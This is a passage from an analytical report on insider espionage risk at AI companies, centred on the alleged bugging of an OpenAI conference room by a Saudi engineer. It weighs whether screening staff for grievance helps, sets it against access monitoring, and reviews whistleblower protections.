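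Senior officials presented the case as a matter of national security from the start, with the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, speaking of protecting American technology from foreign threats. But the complaint does not allege spying. In a filing quoted by Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026), prosecutors left open whether Alfozan wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both. EconoTimes' *FBI Weighs Additional Economic Espionage Charge in OpenAI Recorder Case* (2026) reported in late October that investigators were considering a further charge but had not filed one, and it mentioned no transfer of information to Saudi officials.

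### The messages from a Saudi royal

The alleged link to Saudi Arabia rests largely on WhatsApp messages. Prosecutors say Alfozan was in frequent contact during 2025 and 2026 with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family who wanted him to come home and work on a new AI project. In May 2026 this person allegedly wrote, "Saudi needs you more then the US!" Alfozan allegedly answered "100", which prosecutors read as agreement. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026) recounts the exchange from a report in WIRED.

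If the message is genuine, it appeals to Alfozan's sense of his own importance as well as to patriotism. A talented engineer may well enjoy hearing from a prince or princess that his country needs him. But a recruiter for any national project might write something similar to a citizen working abroad. In the published extracts, the royal doesn't ask for OpenAI's secrets, sympathise over bad treatment or mention a recording.

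According to Newsday's *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026), an Associated Press report, prosecutors say he replied to the royal that he would not leave OpenAI until his stock had vested. He was also exploring other jobs in Saudi Arabia and was already a venture partner at an investment firm in Riyadh. An engineer with these plans could have had a commercial reason to want to know what OpenAI's executives were discussing, with no intelligence service involved.

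Alfozan had talked publicly about going home one day. *OpenAI engineer arrested by FBI for allegedly bugging conference room* (Vartabedian, 2026) describes a September podcast interview in which he recalled meeting Mohammed bin Salman, now the crown prince, in Silicon Valley in 2016. The prince had advised young Saudis to learn at the best technology companies first and then bring their expertise back. Many people who work abroad hope to do this, and it is usually legal. If Alfozan's remarks bear on motive at all, they suggest attachment to his country, which falls under ideology in the MICE list.

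The defendant has no recorded grievance against OpenAI. His lawyers say he had lived in the United States for 15 years and was weeks away from a citizenship interview. They don't claim that OpenAI treated him badly, but a defendant who denies the charge would gain nothing by supplying a motive.

### The dispute over bail

The bail arguments are the closest the evidence has come to a public test. On 19 October Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan held as a flight risk. Prosecutors said he was days away from leaving for Saudi Arabia on a one-way ticket, and that a Saudi military official had paid for his wife and baby son to fly out the day after his arrest. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles had offered to cover his bond. Tse asked whether the consulate would pay even $10 million and compared the offer to a blank cheque.

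His lawyers said he had bought the family's tickets more than two weeks before the alleged installation, and that the couple planned to spend his two months of paternity leave in Saudi Arabia. This makes the trip look less like an escape after a crime was discovered, although it doesn't explain the recorder. The consulate's offer is also ambiguous, because a government might pay to bring home someone who had worked for it or to help a citizen in trouble abroad.

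On 24 November Tse changed his mind and allowed Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond. Alfozan was to pay half, with three old friends guaranteeing the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). He had to wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said. In its motion, the defence said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that they were still investigating.

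The next day prosecutors asked the court to revoke his release, arguing that his ties to Saudi Arabia gave him as much reason to flee as before. A hearing was due on 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*. A ruling on bail cannot establish why someone hid a recorder, or for whom, because it concerns the risk of flight.

### Warnings from companies and staff

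Companies rarely reveal what their own investigators find. Anthropic's securities filing contains one of the few official statements on the subject, a warning that outsiders could put pressure on its staff.

Companies include such warnings partly to protect themselves against shareholder lawsuits, so a warning doesn't mean that something has happened. But a company may not describe a serious danger as only possible when it knows that it has already occurred. In 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission announced that the technology company Unisys would pay $4 million for calling cyber risks hypothetical when it knew of two break-ins. Anthropic's wording is therefore slight evidence that it knew of no major case when it filed. An approach that an employee turned down, or a leak that the company never noticed, might not appear in the filing.

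Jacob Coxon, who worked on training models, has said he is 90 percent sure there are Chinese spies at OpenAI and Anthropic. This is an informed insider's opinion, but he did not work on catching spies, and press accounts of the remark include no specific case to support it.

Coxon could be right even if nearly all of a company's employees were loyal. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that it has 5,000 employees and each has a 1 in 2,000 chance of working for a foreign service. The chance that at least one of them does is about 92 percent. The estimate also doesn't explain how any spies came to be there. A service could have planted them, paid them, threatened their relatives or appealed to their patriotism.

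### Whether a foreign service has used a grievance

No public case shows a foreign intelligence service using a grievance to recruit an employee of an AI company. Of the four cases, only the one at ByteDance includes a reported grievance, and it has no reported link to a foreign service. Two of the other cases have some connection to a foreign government, but no resentment is on record in either.

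A case at Twitter, which was not an AI company, better shows what recruitment inside a technology firm can look like. In the US Department of Justice's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*, prosecutors accuse two Twitter employees, Ahmad Abouammo and Ali Alzabarah, of giving Saudi officials private information about users, including critics of the government. A jury convicted Abouammo in 2022. The US Supreme Court's *Abouammo v. US Joint Appendix* (2026), a collection of documents from his appeal, describes a meeting in London in December 2014 at which a Saudi official gave him a luxury watch and the two discussed an anonymous Twitter account that accused Saudi leaders of corruption. Abouammo later tried to sell the watch for $42,000. Such a gift may flatter the recipient, but Abouammo seems to have been interested in its monetary value.

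According to the criminal complaint sworn by Wu, an FBI agent, the conduct at Twitter began in November 2014, but prosecutors did not charge the men until November 2019. Ding was indicted almost two years after his first upload. If a foreign service had recruited an AI researcher in early 2025, the public might not hear of it until 2027 or 2030, given similar delays.

The absence of a public case is strong evidence that none has happened only if a real one would probably have come out. Suppose someone starts by thinking there is a 50 percent chance that such a recruitment has happened. If a real case had a 10 percent chance of becoming public by now, finding none should lower their estimate only to about 47 percent. If that chance were 80 percent, their estimate should fall to about 17 percent.

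The low figure seems more realistic, and not only because of delay. A company that discovers a leak may prefer to dismiss someone quietly, especially if a trial would alarm investors or reveal more secrets. Counterintelligence officers may leave a suspected spy in place to learn who the handler is, or keep a case secret to protect an informant. Prosecutors who do bring charges usually choose the offence that is easiest to prove. Alfozan's charge, for example, would be the same whether he had made recordings out of anger, for profit or for a government.

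The known cases are also a poor sample of the betrayals that appeals to ego are supposed to produce, because the thefts left evidence. Investigators traced Ding through uploads, and OpenAI's staff found a physical object in a television. If a flatterer gets a researcher to describe an unpublished training method over dinner, the conversation leaves no such trace.

None of the four public cases shows a foreign service using grievance, bribery or blackmail to recruit an AI company employee. This lack of cases is not evidence that recruitment through grievance is common. If undetected spies do work at these companies, the public cases give no reason to think that resentment motivated them.

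## Whether grievance can be used to screen staff, and what reduces the risk

Simple arithmetic suggests that a list of the company's aggrieved employees would be almost useless for deciding whom to watch more closely. A cautious security team might want such a list even without a public case.

### The arithmetic of a watch list

Suppose an AI company has 5,000 staff, one of whom is a spy, and 20 percent of the honest staff are aggrieved. Suppose also that the spy has a 30 percent chance of being aggrieved, the share of American spies since 1990 for whom PERSEREC recorded disgruntlement as a motive. The security team then flags everyone with a grievance.

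About 1,000 people go on the list, and there is a 70 percent chance that the spy is not on it. Before screening, each employee had a 1 in 5,000 chance of being the spy. That chance rises to about 1 in 3,300 for those on the list and falls to about 1 in 5,700 for everyone else. An investigator who spent one working day on each flagged person would need about four years.

The 30 percent figure may be too low, because PERSEREC counted only people whose resentment seemed to be part of the reason they spied. Others may have been resentful but spied for money. But even if every spy were aggrieved, each person on the list would have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the spy.

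The 20 percent figure is a guess. It is close to Gallup's finding that about 18 percent of workers are "actively disengaged", which Moore, Perl and colleagues (2016) cite in a CERT study, *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats*. They also infer from a survey of US federal employees that 45 percent are dissatisfied with their organisation. If 45 percent of honest staff counted as aggrieved and the spy's chance of doing so stayed at 30 percent, a person on the list would be less likely than average to be the spy, at about 1 in 7,500. A looser definition of grievance would catch more spies too, but nobody knows how many more, so the team could not tell whether people on its list were more or less likely than average to be spies.

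Known espionage is also much rarer than one person in 5,000. Wilder, who warns about false positives for this reason, counts 20 arrests of American spies across 1984 and 1985, two exceptional years. In 2015 about 1.2 million people held active top secret clearances. Twenty spies among that many people would be one in 61,000.

### Psychological screening

The US Defense Department has considered more ambitious screening, with psychological tests for all job applicants. Baweja, McGrath and colleagues (2019) reviewed the unclassified research and interviewed nine specialists for a PERSEREC report, *An Evaluation of the Utility of Expanding Psychological Screening*. They concluded that testing all applicants would be premature.

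They accept that some traits, including a tendency towards anger and disgruntlement, are related to attacks by insiders, but it is difficult to use those traits to predict who will attack. Narcissism and introversion are common, so a test for them would flag many harmless people. Research also suggests that between 24 and 50 percent of job applicants deliberately distort their answers, and an infiltrator has more reason to do so than other applicants. The one method designed for security relies on a clinician's judgement instead, but it takes at least three hours per person. Screening a company of 5,000 would therefore take at least 15,000 hours, or roughly eight years of one clinician's time. Wider testing might also damage morale and discourage people from seeking mental health treatment.

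All nine specialists still wanted the department to screen more people, though not everyone. Baweja and colleagues recommend starting with the jobs that have the most sensitive access, and reassessing employees later if coworkers or supervisors report a concern. They chose the nine for their expertise in psychological testing, so the specialists' support for more testing is unsurprising.

Starting with the most sensitive jobs is still sensible. Suppose the spy in the example wants the model weights and is one of the 200 staff, out of 5,000, who can copy them. Each of the 200 then has a 1 in 200 chance of being the spy, 25 times the original chance. Knowing that someone was aggrieved multiplied the original chance by only 1.5.

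### Whether better treatment reduces the risk

An employer can also try to have fewer aggrieved staff. CERT's research on this focuses on perceived organisational support, which includes recognition. The term means how far employees believe their organisation values their contributions, cares about their well-being and treats them fairly.

Moore, Perl and colleagues first rated three cases in which disgruntled insiders had done deliberate harm. Perceived support was low in all three. Two of the insiders had lost interest in their work, but only one was on bad terms with colleagues.

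They then surveyed people who work on insider threats, one per organisation, and got 23 usable responses. Each respondent estimated, on five-point scales, how supported and how fairly treated staff in their organisation felt, and how often staff misused computers to steal or do damage. An organisation that scored one point higher on support scored about one point lower on misuse (a slope of −1.04, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −2.71 to −0.41). The slope for fair treatment (organisational justice) was shallower, at −0.35 (−0.78 to −0.12).

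These figures can't show that support prevents misbehaviour. The same person estimated both support and misbehaviour, so someone with a low opinion of their employer may have rated it poorly on both. Misbehaviour could also reduce support, because an organisation that has suffered several thefts may impose strict controls that make its staff feel less supported. Only 22 percent of respondents answered every question, so the researchers estimated the missing answers statistically. They say the results do not generalise to other organisations.

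The study also includes a computer simulation of an organisation with about 1,000 staff, in which about six insider incidents occur in 20 years. Half as many occur if employees become dissatisfied more slowly and recover faster. But only disgruntled people attack in the simulation, so reducing their number is bound to reduce attacks. The researchers meant the model to illustrate the value of treating people well, yet they assumed that only 2 in every 1,000 disgruntled employees attack in a given year.

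*Reducing Insider Risk Through Positive Deterrence*, later guidance that builds on this work, says the existing research is convincing enough for employers to act now. That is too strong if it means acting to prevent espionage, which hardly any of the research measured. A better reason to act is that clear promotion criteria, regular feedback and fair pay also help an employer keep good staff, so a company loses little by adopting them even if they don't prevent espionage.

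### Theft around resignation

CERT has firmer evidence about when insiders steal. Moore, Cappelli and colleagues (2011), in *A Preliminary Model of Insider Theft of Intellectual Property*, studied 48 cases from American courts. In 56 percent of them, the insider stole within a month of resigning.

CERT sorted the thefts into two groups. In 27 cases the insider acted mostly alone, usually to take what they stole to a new job or their own business. CERT calls them "entitled independents", because many seemed to feel the work belonged to them. In the other 21 cases a leader recruited or guided insiders, often by promising rewards.

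| | Entitled independents | Cases with a leader | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 27 | 21 | 48 |
| Signs of dissatisfaction with the job | 33% | 10% | 23% |
| Stole from their own area of work | 74% | 86% | 79% |
| Stole within a month of resigning | 52% | 62% | 56% |
| Intended to benefit a foreign government or company | 0 | 12 | 12 |

All 12 cases meant to benefit a foreign government or company were in the second group, where only about two of the 21 insiders had shown signs of dissatisfaction. So at most two of those 12 are known to have been unhappy at work. The numbers are small, and court records may leave out grievances that nobody needed to prove. Still, if insiders who steal for foreign benefit were usually driven by resentment, dissatisfaction should have been more common in this group than in the other, but it was less common.

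Praise can make someone who already feels entitled feel more so. One of the researchers met an insider they considered a significant risk. He had been told that his efforts had saved his company "millions of dollars", and they think the compliment strengthened his sense that the work was his. An employer should probably be generous with credit but clear about who owns the result.

A company that reviews a departing employee's activity has to decide how far back to look. Moore, McIntire and colleagues (2013), in *Justification of a Pattern for Detecting Intellectual Property Theft by Departing Insiders*, estimated that about 70 percent of thieves commit their last theft in their final 60 days of employment. They based the estimate on a statistical curve that fitted their 26 cases poorly. The estimate also covers only the timing of thefts, so a reviewer would still have to tell a theft apart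 from ordinary work.

The researchers selected only thieves who had left their jobs, so the figure doesn't show how many leavers steal. Most presumably take nothing. The figure does support a short, routine check of recent downloads for every leaver who had access to valuable secrets, whatever their mood. Such a check at AMSC could have found Dejan Karabasevic's download weeks before he adapted the code in Beijing.

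Because the check applies to everyone, it need not feel like an accusation. A manager can explain it in the same meeting that covers final pay, what remains confidential, and what the person is free to discuss. Greenberg's factory study is a reason to explain it carefully, though he studied pay cuts rather than departures. Threatening to take back equity from people who will not promise silence, as OpenAI's old agreements did, is likely to make a disappointed employee angry.

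### Credit, appeals and odd approaches

Most of the remaining measures have little direct evidence to support them, but they are inexpensive. To reduce disputes over credit, a team can agree at the start of a project what earns authorship and keep a dated record of who did what. When the work has to stay secret, a company could still give the researcher an internal award or a reference that describes their contribution in general terms. Either would have given Ruth some recognition she could show others, even if her name had stayed off the paper.

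People who lose an argument about safety or strategy need a way to appeal. An appeal is worth little if the person who made the decision also hears it, which was part of the problem with Google's committee on the chip-design paper. The losing side will often lose again, but a written answer that addresses their argument at least shows that someone read it. CERT's guidance recommends confidential grievance procedures alongside any system of penalties.

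Former staff also need someone to turn to. A company could give everyone who leaves the name of someone in security who will answer questions about a consulting offer or an invitation abroad. It should do the same for its fiercest critics, and the contact should not use these conversations to find out what they are telling journalists.

Current employees should find it just as easy to report an odd approach, and they need to be able to report it early. Eric O'Neill, the former FBI operative whom Ma quotes, warns that by the time security staff raise concerns, the target may be too emotionally invested to listen. One of the thieves in the 2011 CERT study was looking for a job when she met a man online who falsely claimed to own a competing business. She was reluctant at first, but as the friendship grew she sent him more and more of her employer's confidential information. CERT suggests that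 people in such schemes find it hard to back out, partly because they have already done something punishable. An employee who has already revealed something they shouldn't have is more likely to come forward if the company has promised to treat early reports leniently.

In *A New Approach to Insider Threat Mitigation*, Camp and Williams compared ten spies with seven cases of theft or sabotage at nuclear sites. Most of the spies worked where colleagues rarely reported anything, and reporting was not a strong habit at any of the nuclear sites. One of the spies, Glenn Souther, was a US Navy photographer who worked for the Soviet Union from 1980. He kept strange hours, spent more than he earned and made suspicious trips, but none of his colleagues reported him in nearly a decade. His ex-wife reported his spying in 1982, but investigators dismissed her claim.

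Souther also complained to friends and family about how the Navy treated enlisted personnel, but a great many other sailors must have done the same. His hours and spending were better clues than his opinions. A rule requiring two people to be present when anyone handled the most secret material would have hindered him whatever he thought of the Navy. However, Camp and Williams chose their cases to illustrate lessons, so the cases can't show how often reporting works.

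### When criticism counts as a warning sign

The most serious objection to watching aggrieved staff is that it would punish people for speaking up. Employees who complain often alert a company to its problems, including security problems. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reports that some OpenAI staff raised concerns internally before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022. When OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recorder in a conference room, several former employees said they were not surprised. A watch list based on discontent would have included the people who were trying to prevent such incidents.

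The list would also get worse with use. Once staff learned that complaints counted against them, many would stop complaining, and a spy would have the strongest reason to look content. The team would be left watching the most candid employees. Some of them would find out they were under suspicion, which would give them a real grievance. *Reducing Insider Risk Through Positive Deterrence* describes a follow-up survey in which people who run insider-risk programmes worried that heavy controls could infringe employees' rights, undermine trust and drive away valued staff.

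Security teams can fairly reply that some angry statements deserve attention. In the 2011 CERT study, one insider who was denied a raise stole the company's client database and threatened, as he left, to put the company out of business. A threat like that is a reason to check what the person has copied. Saying that the company is reckless, or that a manager stole your idea, is not a threat, and a company can write its rules so that only threats and security breaches lead to an investigation.

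### Legal protection for whistleblowers

The law protects some of this criticism but leaves large gaps. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against certain employees who report a catastrophic risk or a breach of the act. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to deal with the problem. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

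These protections apply only to employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of suspected lawbreaking. SB 53 also doesn't list journalists or outside safety organisations among those an employee may tell. This matters in disputes like those over Leopold Aschenbrenner and the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026, where OpenAI objected to what they had shared outside the company.

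In the European Union, the Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects people who report breaches inside the company or to the authorities and, in limited circumstances such as an imminent danger to the public, people who go to the press. The European Commission's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a US federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025. It proposed to protect employees who report dangers to the public or security lapses that could let someone, including a foreign power, steal advanced AI technology. Aschenbrenner's memo about OpenAI's security is the sort of warning the bill describes.

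None of these measures helps with a dispute over credit or a missed promotion, unless the employer is retaliating for a protected report.

OpenAI has published a policy on raising concerns, which includes an anonymous hotline. In its 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of that policy, and said it would not use non-disparagement terms to discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns. How well such policies work depends on how the company acts when someone uses them, which outsiders rarely see.

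### Watching access instead of mood

A company can protect its secrets without judging how people feel. It can limit access to files, require a second person's approval for the most sensitive actions, and look for unusual copying. DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026), in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem*, report that researchers responded to the recorder at OpenAI by calling for tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information.

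The company in the earlier example has 5,000 staff and one spy. Assume, again with invented numbers, that one honest employee in 1,000 copies an unusually large number of files in a given month, and that the spy has a 50 percent chance of doing so. An alert for such copying would flag about five honest people, and each person flagged would have about a 1 in 11 chance of being the spy. An investigator can ask five or six people what they were doing, and most will have an ordinary explanation. If a flagged person is also aggrieved, the chance rises to about 1 in 8. This difference is too small to justify keeping records of everyone's complaints, since the investigator would have to speak to everyone flagged anyway.

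Access controls also have limits. In the 48 thefts that CERT studied, 79 percent of the insiders took material from their own area of work, much of which they were authorised to open. To prevent leaks in conversation, a company depends on employees recognising an odd approach and feeling able to report it. They are less likely to report one if they think the security team is looking for disgruntled staff.

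Monitoring can also feel oppressive to staff even when it doesn't track their opinions. In its guidance, CERT suggests combining monitoring with more freedom in how people do their jobs, and asks investigators to look for evidence of a suspect's innocence as well as guilt.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic say they do

Anthropic and OpenAI describe measures that deal mainly with access and conduct. According to Constantin, Anthropic told the Financial Times it uses strict vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. OpenAI has turnstiles and screened-off "tented spaces" in its offices, and keeps private and public meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules. In August 2025 it hired Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, to run corporate security.

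The Chinese business site Huxiu describes several job advertisements in *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026). OpenAI wanted a senior investigator with at least eight years' experience, up from three in early 2024. The investigator would draw on computer logs, access records, public information and interviews, and work with the personnel and legal departments. The required tools include software that detects sensitive data leaving the company and software that flags sudden changes in how someone uses its systems. Anthropic's internal-risk post involves sensitive interviews.

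Software of this kind responds to what people do, so it is closer to monitoring access than monitoring mood. The interviews could involve either, since an investigator may ask an employee about a download or about their loyalty, and the advertisements can't show which happens in practice. Huxiu also reports that some security officers recommend checking employees' finances and social lives, and even using lie detectors. These checks would be far more intrusive, and Baweja and colleagues' warnings about morale would apply to them.

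Technical security still seems to need the most work. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that security assessments put both companies below the third of five levels in a framework by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. RAND describes the third level as enough to stop criminal syndicates and insiders.

Senior people may be the hardest to protect. According to Huxiu, security teams generally cannot overrule executives, and about 90 percent of companies disregard the risk that someone will target them. Screening for grievance could also miss executives who already receive plenty of recognition, since they may not appear on a list of disgruntled staff.
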